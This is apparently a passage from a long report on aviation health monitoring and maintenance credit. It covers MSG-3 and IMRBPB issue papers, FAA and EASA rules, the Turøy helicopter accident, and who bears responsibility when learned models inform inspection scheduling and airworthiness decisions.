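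Working groups go through the aircraft's systems one function at a time. In Level 1 of the analysis, they grade each way a function can fail. They ask whether the flight crew would notice the failure during normal duties, and what the failure would put at risk. The answers lead to one of five categories, numbered 5 to 9:

| Category | Would the crew notice? | What is at risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Yes | Safety |
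| 6 | Yes | The flight schedule or the aircraft's capability |
| 7 | Yes | Money only |
| 8 | No | Safety, if something else also fails |
| 9 | No | No effect on safety |

In Level 2, the group lists the causes of each failure and assigns tasks to address them. A task may be lubrication, a check that something works, an inspection, a restoration or a replacement at a fixed age. For the bearing, the group would call for an inspection of the oil system at a set interval of hours. If no task can keep the aircraft safe, the group recommends a redesign.

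Changes to MSG-3 need the approval of the International Maintenance Review Board Policy Board (IMRBPB), a group of aviation regulators that publishes its decisions as numbered issue papers. IP 180, dated April 2018, added Level 3, a third step for considering whether monitoring could do the job of the "classic" task from Level 2. The result can be an alternative, which replaces the classic task completely, or a hybrid, which combines monitoring with some form of the classic task. The 500-hour check with a sensor is a hybrid. If the manufacturer dropped the chip-detector check altogether, the sensor would be an alternative.

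Monitoring can be an alternative to the scheduled inspection only if it covers every cause of the failure. Suppose a valve can stick because its motor wears out or because its shaft corrodes, and the monitoring can detect only the worn motor. It cannot be an alternative, because nobody would be looking for corrosion. Boeing's representative pointed out that the original order of questions could lead the group to choose a hybrid even when it achieved nothing, for instance because corrosion was the more serious cause and still needed the standard inspection. The airline would then have two tasks where one had been enough. IMRBPB (2023) accepted Boeing's correction as IP 211. The group now decides last whether monitoring would be effective, once it knows whether it is considering an alternative or a hybrid.

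### Who answers for the ground computer

IP 180 required certification staff to approve the "associated system features". Early users disagreed about whether these included computers on the ground. IMRBPB's *Amendment to IP180 to clarify system features to be certified* (2021), also known as IP 197, settled the matter by inserting the word "on-aircraft".

Airbus and Boeing each proposed that the manufacturer be responsible for the data until they leave the aircraft. Under Boeing's proposal, the airline would be responsible for the transmission and everything on the ground, with its local regulator's approval. Airbus would leave the ground equipment and methods to the operator's national authority. The manufacturer would not have to help develop them, but it would have to identify the data and the alert criteria. The board considered the two proposals consistent but too detailed for MSG-3.

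Learned models often run on the ground, so under IP 197 the type-certification staff who examine the sensor would not necessarily examine the model that interprets its readings. The airline and its regulator would have to do that, and they have no agreed minimum performance to apply. The FAA gives the manufacturer a larger role, saying the design approval holder should set minimum standards for the analysis, whoever carries it out, based on how critical the monitored system is.

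### Whether credit stops at safety

Henry and colleagues, who built the small engine model with readable parts, describe maintenance credit as limited to non-safety tasks, which is correct within MSG-3. IP 180 says that the use of monitoring "is limited to non-safety tasks", and IP 197 kept those words. In 2023, a representative of the helicopter manufacturers told the IMRBPB that categories 5 and 8 were outside Level 3. EASA's list of issue papers, which runs to May 2026, includes no later paper on health monitoring. A working group therefore cannot use Level 3 to replace an inspection for a safety failure, however accurate the monitoring is. The oil-debris credit would be possible by this route only if the group classified the bearing failure as non-safety.

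The original sentence also barred monitoring from any task that covered a candidate certification maintenance requirement, even if the group had not graded it as a safety task. The manufacturer proposes these checks during certification, typically to find a hidden failure before a second one makes it dangerous. According to the Canadian regulator's representative in the minutes of IMRBPB (2025), the board has since removed all references to these candidates from MSG-3. They now belong entirely to the certification process, so removing the references does not open safety tasks to Level 3.

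The FAA explicitly provides for monitoring critical systems. Monitoring might fulfil an airworthiness limitation, a certification maintenance requirement or an airworthiness directive (a binding order to correct an unsafe condition). In each case, the FAA classes failure of the monitored system as critical by default.

The two positions are compatible because they concern different tasks. Working groups use MSG-3 to write the maintenance review board report, from which the manufacturer and then the airline develop their own programmes. Airworthiness limitations, certification maintenance requirements and directives are mandatory, and a working group cannot change them. Anyone who wants to use monitoring to meet one of these requirements has to convince the authority that imposed it. The FAA's "critical" label determines how strong the evidence and the data protection must be, but it does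 not grant permission. The FAA adds that monitoring does not relieve an operator of any existing obligation.

So Henry and colleagues' statement is too broad to describe credit in general. Airlines already have one precedent for relying on monitoring where safety is at stake. SAE International's guidance *Utilizing Integrated Vehicle Health Management Systems for Airworthiness Credit* (ARP7122, 2025) notes that operators have long used ground-based engine monitoring to help meet the rules for twin-engine flights far from an airport.

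### Credit when there was no old task

When a manufacturer designs an engine with a debris sensor from the start, the engine has no history of 100-hour chip detector checks, so nobody can count how many the sensor saves. Rajamani calls the benefit in this case an airworthiness credit. ARP7122 uses this more general term throughout.

Approval is harder when there is no old inspection task to compare the sensor with. If there is one, the applicant can try to show that the sensor finds at least as many failing bearings as the technicians did. Otherwise, the applicant has to show directly that the design is safe enough with the sensor, including when the sensor fails. Level 3 does not help, because it starts from a classic task. Rajamani, who helped write ARP7122, cites this gap as one reason for writing it.

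The document reduces the design work to nine questions. The first is whether the monitoring is worth having. The next six concern its design, including what counts as success, what happens if it fails and what would limit the harm. The last two cover documentation, maintaining the monitoring system and continuing to check its results in service. The questions apply to the whole chain, from the sensor to the computer on the ground.

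One way to limit the harm is to avoid depending on a single computer. Rajamani describes the FAA's 2003 guidance for helicopter monitoring, which suggests processing the data on two different kinds of hardware, retrieving it by parallel paths or having separate teams write the software. A disagreement between the two results is a reason to inspect the part. Two neural networks trained on the same records might well make the same mistakes, so they would offer less protection than two different kinds of computer.

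SAE International says that ARP7122 does not answer the question "How much mitigation and evidence are enough?" The applicant and the regulator have to settle that using existing guidance. The document's legal standing in Europe is uncertain. When an SAE committee member described such documents to the IMRBPB in 2023, another participant objected that a "recommended practice" is not a standard. An EASA official replied that this could be a problem because EU rules refer to "recognized standards".

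### Getting permission from the FAA

Before an American airline can claim credit for monitoring, even monitoring that works well, the FAA expects the design approval holder to get the system "certified for credit". This design approval covers monitoring that adds to, replaces or intervenes in accepted maintenance practice. The airline must be able to identify the approval in one of the manufacturer's documents or in the certificate for a later modification.

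Certification work begins with the part of the aircraft that benefits from the monitoring, which the FAA calls the root system. In the FAA's example, tyre-pressure readings help with landing-gear maintenance, and tyre pressure is the root system. The design approval holder works out how serious a failure of the root system would be, then sets requirements to match: how often to sample the data, how often to send them, how long an interruption can last and how accurate the analysis must be.

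The airline then applies to use the system, at least 90 days before it intends to start. Its application has to cover:

- the fleet, and which of the system's functions the airline will use on it;
- the manufacturer's information on the purpose of the data, the analysis, the security of the data and the method of dealing with gaps;
- the department that will run the programme, and how it will learn of alerts and of failures in the data chain;
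- the training of everyone involved, from data analysts to inspectors;
- the storage of the data, and the procedures for using them to judge airworthiness or change the maintenance programme.

If the FAA agrees, it issues specification D302, an entry in the document that lists what the airline is allowed to do. The airline can then use the monitoring data in its reliability programme, through which it justifies longer or shorter intervals from its own experience. Only data from a system certified for credit can support extending the alert levels that an approved programme depends on. The airline also needs a procedure for assessing later changes to the fleet, since a modified aircraft may no longer match the one the FAA approved.

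D302 does not allow monitoring to replace a required inspection item. These items are jobs that could endanger the aircraft if done badly, so a second authorised person must inspect the work. A debris sensor might show that a new bearing is not flaking, but it would not show that the mechanic fitted and locked every part correctly.

The FAA describes its guidance as one acceptable way to comply with the rules. An operator may propose another way but must still comply with the rules.

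### When the data stop arriving

Credit makes lost data more serious. If the debris sensor fails 20 hours after a chip-detector check, the next check is 480 hours away under the new programme, instead of 80 under the old one, and nobody checks the oil for metal until then.

The FAA therefore wants operators to identify any loss of data "at the earliest opportunity", through an automatic alert or a trained technician. The design approval holder decides in advance how much missing data the system can tolerate. If more is missing, technicians may have to go back to the classic task. For the bearing, it would be sensible to return to 100-hour checks, counted from the last check, until the sensor works again. The airline needs to keep the tools, instructions and skills for a job it now rarely does.

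An onboard unit can sometimes store readings during a break in transmission and send them later, which the FAA accepts as a way to fill gaps in the record. The delay still reduces the warning time. If flaking is detectable for only 60 hours and the readings arrive 50 hours late, planners have at most 10 hours left to act.

Gaps in monitoring data can also mislead an airline about its whole fleet. If the aircraft on its hottest and dustiest routes have the worst data links, the remaining data will make the fleet look healthier than it is, and the airline may want to extend an interval because it sees little wear. The FAA asks operators to account for such gaps when they use combined data to extend a task. The bias depends on which aircraft the readings are missing from, so counting the missing readings would not be enough.

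An airline that buys a monitored aircraft from an operator without D302 may also lack the data history that its programme relies on. The FAA suggests a procedure for adding such aircraft to the programme, which may include a transitional maintenance programme.

### Credits in service

Few credits of this kind are publicly documented. At the 2025 meeting of the IMRBPB, seven years after IP 180, Boeing's representative said that regulators had approved maintenance review board reports that included monitoring, but that it was too early to assess how well the monitoring worked. Airbus expected its first applications by the end of that year and described the work as a trial, likely to focus on the next generation of aircraft. The board's chairman thought monitoring fitted neither scheduled nor unscheduled maintenance, and a regulator from the United Arab Emirates suggested treating it as a scheduled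 task with a continuous interval.

Rajamani reports that two of the five detailed examples in ARP7122 are Delta Air Lines projects that monitor aircraft structures. One monitors the Boeing 737NG's aft pressure bulkhead, the wall that holds in cabin pressure at the rear of the aircraft. The other monitors the structure around Wi-Fi antennas on the 737-800. SAE International describes the document's examples as successful cases of approved credit, except for one whose approval was still in progress in 2024.

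Structural monitoring can be easier to justify than a forecast of remaining life. MSG-3 already includes scheduled structural health monitoring among its types of inspection. A technician can read fixed sensors at a set interval instead of gaining access to the structure and looking for a crack. The interval need not depend on a prediction. Delta's projects are therefore good evidence that regulators will accept sensors in place of visual inspection, but they do little to show that regulators would let a learned model decide when to inspect.

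Delta wants to monitor corrosion next. Its representative told the IMRBPB in 2023 that moisture sensors would be an easier start than sensors for corrosion itself. Mechanics could open and clean a damp area before the metal corroded. EASA's materials expert wanted the manufacturer involved in any project that affected the aircraft's main structure. If another company designs the monitoring, the manufacturer may no longer learn how its structure is ageing, because the inspections that supplied those findings have stopped.

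Helicopters have had vibration monitoring for decades, but at the same meeting the helicopter manufacturers' representative said that no HUMS had yet been certified for credit under IP 170, the 2017 issue paper on the subject. The manufacturers also had little interest in Level 3, because most of the parts monitored by HUMS can have failures in categories 5 and 8. MSG-3 does not let monitoring replace the inspection for those parts, even though a warning would be most valuable for them.

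The board did accept a more modest use of HUMS in 2023. Under IP 209, working groups can take account of recorded usage when they set intervals for overhauling or discarding parts. A gearbox that has always run at low power may have used up less of its permitted life than one that has carried heavy loads for the same number of hours. This approach doesn't require anyone to detect damage, but the records must be right and the chosen measure of use must reflect how the part wears. The UK regulator's representative doubted that a working group could judge something so complex.

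By 2024, the fixed-wing group behind MSG-3 had added machine learning to its subjects of interest. The IMRBPB minutes record its chairman asking how far the industry could rely on AI to replace classic maintenance tasks.

### What monitoring could not see at Turøy

On 29 April 2016, the main rotor of an Airbus EC225 LP helicopter, registered LN-OJF, came off in flight near Turøy, on the west coast of Norway. All 13 people on board died. The helicopter had a similar gearbox to G-REDL, another member of the Super Puma family, which had crashed seven years earlier.

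Norway's accident investigation board reported in 2018 that a planet gear had again broken from fatigue. The crack started at a tiny pit in the surface on which the gear's bearing rollers run, then grew below the surface and shed few metal particles before the gear broke. The crew had no warning. The investigators concluded that neither the maintenance procedures nor the monitoring systems on the helicopter at the time were likely to have detected the failure.

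The usual test for replacing an inspection is that the monitoring must detect a fault at least as well as the old task. If neither the chip-detector inspections nor vibration monitoring could detect this crack, the monitoring would have passed that test while offering no protection. EASA's rule of three data reviews within the warning period is more useful in such a case. If no one can show that the damage becomes detectable in time, there is no warning period from which to set a review interval, and so no basis for credit.

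Refusing the credit would not have prevented the loss of LN-OJF, however, because the existing inspections were also unlikely to find the crack. MSG-3 calls for redesigning a part when no maintenance task can control a failure that affects safety. The regulators did something similar. When EASA allowed the type to fly again in October 2016, it permitted only one of the two planet-gear designs then in use, shortened the gears' permitted life and required more frequent checks for metal particles.

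A maintenance credit has to specify the kind of damage it covers. Evidence that a sensor detects a flaking bearing, which sheds plenty of metal, does not support relying on it to detect a crack that sheds little. Applying the rule that an alternative must cover every cause of a failure would reveal this difference only if the working group had listed this kind of crack as a cause. According to the Norwegian investigators, the gearbox's designers had not foreseen that a crack could grow so far with so little flaking.

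## Who decides that an aircraft is fit to fly

A maintenance credit establishes what an airline may rely on across a fleet. Someone must still judge whether each aircraft is fit for its next flight, and someone must sign for any work on it. A learned model may influence both decisions, so it matters who makes them, what qualifications they need and what they are responsible for.

### Three decisions about one bearing

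Suppose a model estimates that an engine bearing has 80 hours left, and the planner books a replacement for Tuesday night, about 30 flying hours away. This planning decision determines when someone will work on the engine, but it doesn't establish that the engine is safe to run until then.

The FAA uses the term "airworthiness determination" for a decision, based solely on monitoring certified for credit, that an aircraft system is in a condition for safe operation. For example, a technician makes an airworthiness determination when a crew reports an odd vibration and the technician concludes from such monitoring alone that the engine can keep running. If the technician also inspected the bearing, the decision would fall outside this definition.

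On Tuesday night mechanics replace the bearing. An authorised person then certifies their work by signing the release to service, known in American rules as approval for return to service.

The same forecast can bear on all three decisions, but it isn't equally good evidence for each. An estimate of 80 hours is a good reason to choose Tuesday but a weaker reason to dismiss Monday's vibration, which may have a cause the model doesn't account for. It is no evidence that the mechanics fitted the new bearing correctly.

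### Certificates and contracts in the United States

Under the FAA's guidance, anyone who uses monitoring data to decide whether an aircraft is airworthy needs a personal certificate under Part 65, the American rules for aviation staff other than flight crew. This can be an Airframe and Powerplant certificate, the standard mechanic's qualification. Airlines, repair stations and some smaller operators can instead use staff with a repairman certificate.

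The FAA gives two examples of a monitoring reading replacing a physical check. In the first, a technician tracing a fault might use the data to confirm that a component works, instead of removing panels to reach and test it. In the second, the minimum equipment list might allow a flight with one valve out of use if someone first confirms that another valve is shut. Monitoring can supply that confirmation if the design approval holder has provided for it in the relevant manual.

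An analyst without a certificate can run the model, discard a faulty reading and report that the vibration looks normal. Only the certificate holder can conclude that the engine is safe to operate, but the holder may well understand the model less than the analyst does. A mechanic's certificate shows that its holder knows aircraft, not that they can recognise when a neural network is working outside the conditions it was trained for. The FAA expects operators to revise their training after significant changes in technology, and replacing a fixed limit with a learned model would presumably count as one.

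Staff who adjust the maintenance programme, for instance by using monitoring data to lengthen the interval between inspections, need training but may not need a Part 65 certificate. The FAA's reason is that they act under the operator's certificate.

A person needs a qualification to confirm the position of one valve on one aircraft, but may not need one to change a maintenance interval for a hundred aircraft. The FAA controls programme changes by authorising the operator's programme and the methods for changing it. This is probably a better check on a fleet-wide decision than one mechanic's certificate would be, but it means that no individual has to take personal responsibility for the new interval.

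Contracting out the analysis does not move these duties to the contractor. If a manufacturer's analyst wrongly reports that a bearing is healthy, and an airline's mechanic accepts the report and keeps the engine in service, the mechanic has made the determination and the airline remains responsible for the programme that led to it. The airline may have a separate claim against the manufacturer under their contract.

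An airline also has to keep the data behind each determination available to the FAA and accident investigators, and should have a procedure for protecting that data after an accident. If the monitoring used a fixed limit, an investigator could compare the stored readings with that limit again. For a learned model, the investigator would also need the version that produced the estimate, since a later version might produce a different one.

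Technicians may use monitoring to test an aircraft before they approve its return to service, but only if the design approval holder's maintenance instructions include it. After replacing a bearing, for example, they might run the engine and check its vibration. An airline could not use another supplier's model in place of this test unless the instructions mentioned that model.

### The division of work in Europe

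The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1321/2014* (2014), the main EU law on keeping aircraft airworthy, defines continuing airworthiness as all the processes that keep an aircraft compliant and in a condition for safe operation throughout its life. For an airline, the work falls to three groups:

- The continuing airworthiness management organisation (CAMO) plans the maintenance, and also decides who does it and to what standard.
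- The maintenance organisation carries out the work and is responsible for the tasks it performs.
- Certifying staff release the aircraft or component after maintenance.

EASA's *Annex I (Part-M)*, which sets out the detailed EU rules together with EASA's guidance, describes the operator as "ultimately responsible" for the airworthiness of its aircraft. An airline normally has to hold the CAMO approval itself. Airlines in the same business group may share one CAMO, which is then responsible for performing the management tasks, but each airline must still make sure that the CAMO can perform them.

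An outside software supplier therefore cannot become an airline's CAMO by signing a contract. It can sell forecasts, but the CAMO remains responsible for how it uses them. The UK CAA's *CAMO.A.315 Continuing airworthiness management* gives the CAMO a similar role, requiring it to make sure that a maintenance programme is developed and controlled for every aircraft it manages.

A forecast normally reaches the CAMO's planners first, but the decision can pass to certifying staff if someone finds a defect. Under the European Commission's original 2014 text, only authorised certifying staff may decide whether a defect seriously endangers flight safety, and therefore which repairs can wait, except when a pilot uses the approved minimum equipment list.

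In the bearing example, the planner can choose between Tuesday and Friday as long as the only evidence is a forecast of 80 hours. If a technician finds metal flakes on Monday, the planner can no longer choose Friday based on that forecast. Certifying staff must use the maintenance data to decide whether the engine may run until Friday. If the manual sets a debris limit that doesn't take the forecast into account, the limit applies even if the model still predicts 80 hours.

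The CAMO's freedom to postpone scheduled work is also limited. A national authority approves the maintenance programme and may let the CAMO approve some changes under an agreed procedure. Under Part-M, however, the authority must directly approve longer intervals between safety-related tasks. EASA must approve longer intervals for airworthiness limitations. If the CAMO cannot complete a single check on time, it needs an agreed procedure for postponing it.

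When a maintenance programme comes from the maintenance review board process, EASA's guidance counts any associated health monitoring as part of the programme. An airline that replaces the model behind an approved interval might therefore be changing the programme as well as the software, and would be wise to ask its authority first.

### When a model informs, recommends or schedules

A model may make a small or large part of a planning decision. EASA's concept paper on machine learning (Issue 02, March 2024) sorts AI systems into levels by how people and the system share the work. The paper is preliminary guidance and not law. One of its examples is a model that predicts corrosion.

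Airlines currently control corrosion by inspecting aircraft at fixed intervals, which they set for a whole fleet and sometimes adjust based on how much corrosion they find. But one aircraft may have spent its life carrying seafood on humid coastal routes, while another of the same age flew from a dry inland airport.

EASA proposes training a model on where each aircraft has been and the conditions there, including temperature, rainfall, de-icing fluid and pollution, as well as its cargo, repairs and earlier inspection findings. The model would estimate the corrosion risk at particular places in each aircraft. The CAMO could then open the floor of a coastal aircraft early, before corrosion became severe, and leave the floor of an inland aircraft closed for longer. Postponing an inspection saves money and time on the ground, and avoids the damage that mechanics can cause while getting access.

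The corrosion model's level depends on what it does with the estimate:

| EASA level | What the corrosion system does | What people at the CAMO do |
|---|---|---|
| 1A, human augmentation | Shows the estimated risk in each area | Decide whether and when to inspect |
| 1B, human assistance | Helps the planner choose an inspection date | Accept the date or choose another |
| 3A, advanced automation | Schedules inspections automatically | Take no part in scheduling |

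A Level 2 system makes some decisions or takes some actions under human supervision. EASA gives no Level 2 version of the example, but a program that booked corrosion inspections while a planner watched and could cancel them would probably fit.

The line between informing and recommending is hard to draw, and EASA classifies the example inconsistently. It first assigns Level 1B to a system that helps the planner decide when to inspect, then says the system might be only 1A because the planner also has to consider hangar space, access and other jobs. The formal classification is 1A, on the grounds that the system gives no "suggestion for action". Yet EASA's summary of the example lists the time to inspect among the outputs at that level, and an inspection date looks very much like a suggestion for action.

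An airline could find out how much its planners decide by counting how often they choose a different date from the one the model proposes. If they changed only two dates in a thousand, the model would in effect be doing the scheduling, whatever its official level. The planners might be agreeing because the model was accurate, but the airline would then be relying on that accuracy and should look for evidence of it.

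Only Level 3A removes people from scheduling altogether, and EASA thinks this is possible only if the CAMO could ignore the practical and economic side of planning. Technicians would still carry out every inspection the system ordered.

### What the 2026 draft changes

In June 2026, EASA (2026) published Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper and took comments until 12 August. The proposal extends the guidance to Level 3, where the human user may be "remotely present, or not present" during the operation. EASA mentions no change to the corrosion example in its announcement.

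A paper that EASA (2026) prepared for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities describes the current levels, including a new Level 0 for systems that gather and analyse information but have no direct contact with a user and no link to a decision. A program that only assembled the weather records might fit Level 0, but the corrosion model would not drop to it, because a planner sees the model's estimate and uses it to choose a date.

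*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the draft's opening chapters, reports that at Level 3A a person oversees the system from a distance and steps in when it raises an alert, while at Level 3B nobody is involved. Level 3A oversight would not help much with the corrosion scheduler. If the model underestimated the corrosion in one area, it would postpone the inspection without raising an alert, so the supervisor would have no reason to step in.

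According to the same essay, the draft also allows an independent system to take over the supervisor's job. That system could catch the mistake if it had different evidence, such as readings from moisture sensors under the floor.

### Whether a signature keeps people responsible

EASA expects Level 1 systems to need no change in the EU's continuing-airworthiness framework, because a person still signs for every maintenance task and releases the aircraft. Behind this lies a common argument for human oversight:

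1. A person signs before the aircraft returns to service.
2. That person can check the model's output.
3. That person can overrule it.
4. So responsibility stays with people.

A person signs for all completed maintenance, but the signature covers the work, and a forecast mainly affects when the work is done. For example, the certifying engineer who releases an aircraft after a bearing replacement does not certify that the bearing was replaced soon enough. In Europe the CAMO sets the date as an organisation, and in the United States the staff who change an interval act under the operator's certificate.

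Whether an inspector can check a model's output depends on what the model estimates. In another of EASA's examples, software marks possible damage on infrared images of an aircraft's structure. The inspector can look at the image again or test the structure before signing. But EASA warns that inspectors who trust the software may look less carefully where it marks no damage, which fits the evidence on over-reliance.

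The corrosion estimate is harder to check. A planner can confirm that the aircraft flew the recorded routes, but cannot work out from rainfall figures how much metal has corroded under a galley. The only thorough check is to open the floor and look, which the model is used to avoid. Similarly, the technician who kept the engine running on Monday relied only on monitoring, and had nothing to compare it with unless someone opened the engine.

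European rules sometimes let a person sign on the basis of other people's observations. After certain repairs, some of the necessary readings can be taken only during a test flight, and the maintenance organisation may rely on the crew to record them. It has to appoint the crew members and brief them in advance on what to check and how to report it. For software, the corresponding safeguard is to gather evidence that it is reliable before anyone depends on it. EASA's conference paper proposes that a tool should go through a qualification process that matches the risk if staff rely on its output for a safety-related activity without fully and independently verifying it.

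EASA says that people can always overrule the model, either by inspecting an aircraft when the system has not requested it or by rejecting a request. But if the approved programme requires an inspection whenever the estimated risk reaches a certain level, a planner who disagrees cannot simply reject the request and has to follow the postponement procedure. The rules sensibly make it easier to add an inspection than to skip one.

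However, being able to overrule a model is of little use without a reason to do so. A scheduler who receives only a due date, as at the ReMAP workshop participants' organisation, could book the job earlier but could not tell if the date was wrong.

Legal responsibility stays with people even if nobody can check or overrule the model, because the operator answers for the airworthiness of its aircraft however it chose its inspection dates. But "responsible" can also mean that someone could have prevented the failure. That requires the ability to check and overrule the model, and signing off does not give anyone that ability. An airline could be fully responsible in law for a corrosion failure that none of its staff had a realistic chance of preventing.

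EASA seems to accept this. Its conference paper says that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", and calls for that person to have a clear and workable role, with training, alerts and the means to override the system and recover from its mistakes.

### The inspection that nobody signs for

The argument from signatures is weakest when the CAMO postpones an inspection because of a model's estimate. Suppose an approved programme lets the CAMO schedule corrosion inspections according to estimated risk. Technicians would normally inspect the area under an aircraft's galley after six years, but the model estimates little corrosion, so the CAMO delays the inspection until year eight.

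The aircraft comes in for a large check at six years. Technicians complete several hundred other tasks, and certifying staff release the aircraft. Nobody signs for the area under the galley, because no task card mentions it. A pre-flight check of the records shows nothing overdue, because the due date has moved. If the estimate was wrong, corrosion can spread for two more years without anyone breaking a rule or signing a false statement.

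Arguably, the decision was approved. If the inspection is a safety-related task, the authority had to directly approve the longer interval or the method for setting it. This is a serious safeguard, and the authority can ask for evidence from the whole fleet, which a certifying engineer on a night shift cannot.

An approved fixed interval also covers thousands of inspections, but it guarantees that someone will eventually look in every area. If technicians find more corrosion than expected, the airline can shorten the interval. But an area could stay closed for as long as a model keeps giving it low estimates. A maximum interval would prevent this and seems a reasonable condition for an authority to impose.

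The other answer, from EASA, is that people can always order an inspection. Mechanics also notice corrosion when they open areas for unrelated reasons. But someone has to think of ordering the inspection, and the two kinds of output that EASA considers for the corrosion system do little to prompt this. The engineer receives either a regular report, perhaps weekly, on the state of the aircraft or a warning when an area reaches a chosen level of risk.

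A warning system never draws attention to an area whose risk it has underestimated. A weekly report does include that area, but for a fleet of 50 aircraft with 200 areas each, it would contain 10,000 estimates. Engineers would concentrate on the highest estimates, and a dangerous underestimate would be among the lowest.

An airline could deal with this by inspecting a random sample of the postponed areas on the original date. Suppose the model has postponed 200 inspections and is badly wrong about 10 of them. If technicians inspect 20 of the 200 areas, they have about a 66% chance of finding at least one of the 10. The airline still avoids the other 180 inspections.

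The random inspections would also improve the model, which learns partly from earlier findings. If technicians open only the areas with high estimates, the airline collects almost no evidence about whether the low estimates are right. But a sample of this size would reveal a problem without finding every affected area. An airline that found one badly corroded area in its sample could still have up to nine more among the 180 it had left closed, and would be wise to return to the original dates until it understood the error.

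The right to order an inspection therefore answers the objection only if the airline uses it routinely. Staff who inspect an area whose inspection has been postponed only when they already suspect a problem are unlikely to find the model's worst mistakes.

### From release to withdrawal

EASA thinks Level 2 systems might fit within the current maintenance rules, but a person would have to supervise and sign for the system's work, which could limit what the system may do. Level 3 systems would need major changes to the rules.

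The current rules divide maintenance into tasks with a definite end. When a task is complete, a person signs for it, and the aircraft returns to service only after a person explicitly decides that it should. Under full automation, a system would assess the aircraft's condition, and the aircraft would keep flying until the system found something wrong. EASA calls this "withdrawal from service by systems finding lack of airworthiness".

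This would reverse the effect of missing information. At present, an aircraft stays on the ground after maintenance if the release signature is missing. If nothing but a system's finding could ground the aircraft, it would stay in service whenever the system produced no finding. That might be because the aircraft is healthy, but it might also be because a sensor has failed or the system cannot detect that kind of damage.

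A partial remedy would be to require regular confirmation that the aircraft is healthy, and to ground it if the confirmation does not arrive. This would catch a dead sensor or a broken data link. It would not have caught the gearbox crack that brought down the helicopter at Turøy, because a system that could not detect the crack would have kept sending the confirmation.

Aircraft already fly between maintenance visits without a new release for every flight, until a crew, a technician or an alert gives someone a reason to stop them. Withdrawing aircraft automatically could catch some damage sooner than people would. But losing the scheduled checks, when people have to look at the aircraft whether or not anything seems wrong, would matter more.

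That loss could begin well before full automation. With EASA's Level 3A corrosion scheduler, technicians would still do the inspections and certifying staff would still sign for them. An airline could therefore keep every signature it has today even though nobody at the CAMO had decided which inspections to leave out.

EASA has not settled who would be responsible for such a decision. Its conference paper lists responsibility under advanced automation among the questions authorities should ask applicants. Any new rule would also need wide agreement. About a dozen countries certify the designs of large aeroplanes, but more than a hundred register aircraft and oversee their maintenance, some under completely different regulations.

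## What pilots are told

The captain has to accept the aircraft before each flight, usually knowing less about the condition of its parts than the airline's engineers do. The captain will probably never see an analyst's forecast that an engine bearing will last another 80 hours.

### Warnings, the technical log and forecasts

Pilots learn about technical problems mainly from cockpit warnings and the technical log, the record of defects and repairs that goes with the aircraft. The log includes deferred defects, which staff have left for later repair under approved conditions.

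Pilots normally respond to a cockpit warning by following a checklist. *Aircraft Accident Report 2/2014* (Sleight, 2014), an investigation for the UK's AAIB, reproduces the four levels of urgency in the flight manual of the EC225, a Super Puma helicopter. Depending on the fault, the crew must land or ditch immediately, land at the nearest safe site, limit the duration of the flight, or continue. In one operator's version, "continue" means completing the planned flight and reporting the fault back at base.

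A forecast of 80 hours would belong in the last group, so there is little reason to show it to a crew on a two-hour flight. Designers have long divided the work this way. In *Analysis of Regulatory Guidance for Health Monitoring*, a 2000 study for NASA, Munns, Beard and colleagues expected diagnosis to take place on board in real time and prognosis on the ground. They also thought that health information might go to pilots or air traffic controllers if it allowed an effective response in flight. In *Predictive Maintenance Analytics and Implementation for Aircraft*, a 2022 review with a co-author at Airbus, Stanton, Munir and colleagues still separate real-time guidance for pilots from prognostics, which they link to maintenance schedules.

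Forecasts normally go from the analyst to maintenance control, though some airlines may also brief their crews on them. Boeing advertises that its monitoring service sends alerts to airlines' maintenance software. The FAA's list of staff who should belong to a monitoring programme includes maintenance control, technicians and data analysts but not pilots, although operators may add other people.

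A forecast may not appear in the technical log. If the planner books a bearing replacement for Tuesday but no reading has crossed a limit, there is no defect to record, and the captain who flies the aircraft on Monday may find nothing in the log about the bearing.

### The captain's duty

US regulations (14 CFR 91.7) make the pilot in command responsible for determining whether the aircraft is in a condition for safe flight. The pilot must discontinue the flight if the aircraft becomes unairworthy. Before each flight, an airline captain must check the status of every irregularity in the log at the end of the previous flight. Under the European rules for commercial flights (CAT.GEN.MPA.105), the commander decides whether to accept an aircraft with defects that the minimum equipment list (MEL) allows.

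These rules do not mention forecasts of component life. American airlines also have dispatchers, who share responsibility with the captain for planning a flight. The regulations require dispatchers to tell the captain about airport conditions, navigation facilities and weather that may affect safety, but do not mention such forecasts either.

A captain can judge only from the available evidence, such as the log, the pre-flight inspection and the cockpit indications. It would be unreasonable to expect a captain to consider a forecast that maintenance control had not shared. If the forecast later proved important, the airline would have to explain why its staff had withheld it.

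The forecast often would not change a captain's decision to accept an aircraft. If a bearing will fail between 70 and 90 hours from now and the next flight lasts five hours, the captain could accept the aircraft with or without that information.

Suppose a bearing was forecast to fail between 20 and 140 hours, with every moment equally likely, and has now run for 25 hours. It would have about a 4% chance of failing during a five-hour flight. Maintenance control should not offer that aircraft to the captain. If it did, the captain could hardly judge the aircraft's condition without knowing the forecast. Telling the captain would add a second check on the decision made on the ground, but it would be a poor substitute for making that decision properly.

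The harder cases involve a forecast that is acceptable by itself but matters when combined with another problem. The Boeing 787 that lost cabin pressure in 2017 took off with one air-conditioning system off, as the MEL allowed, and with unresolved alerts about the other. A captain who knew about those alerts would have had good reason to question the deferral. Airlines could reasonably require maintenance control to pass on a forecast or unresolved alert whenever it affects a decision the captain must make, such as accepting a deferred defect or flying a route far from any airport.

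### Monitoring and the minimum equipment list

The FAA says monitoring can help to justify a flight under the minimum equipment list (MEL) when another component is defective. For example, a sensor can confirm that a second valve is shut while the first is out of use. The captain sees that repair of the first valve has been deferred, but may not know whether a mechanic looked at the second valve or read its position from a sensor.

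Second, the monitoring system may itself be inoperative. Airlines develop their own MELs from a master list, and the design approval holder can apply for an entry in that list that allows flight with some or all of the onboard monitoring out of use. The FAA recommends applying early, so that the entry is ready when the system is certified.

The minimum equipment list (MEL) does not cover computers on the ground. The captain's list of deferred defects can therefore include a broken sensor on the aircraft but not a broken ground computer, even if either failure would leave the bearing unmonitored. The airline has to handle the ground failure through its procedures for missing data.

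An airline could run into trouble if it used the MEL in both ways at once. Suppose staff defer the first valve because monitoring shows that the second is shut, and the monitoring then fails at the next airport. The MEL might allow either defect by itself, but the valve was deferred on the evidence of the monitoring, so someone now has to check the second valve by hand. The airline would need to link the two entries, since a captain reading them separately could easily miss the connection.

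### Should forecasts appear in flight?

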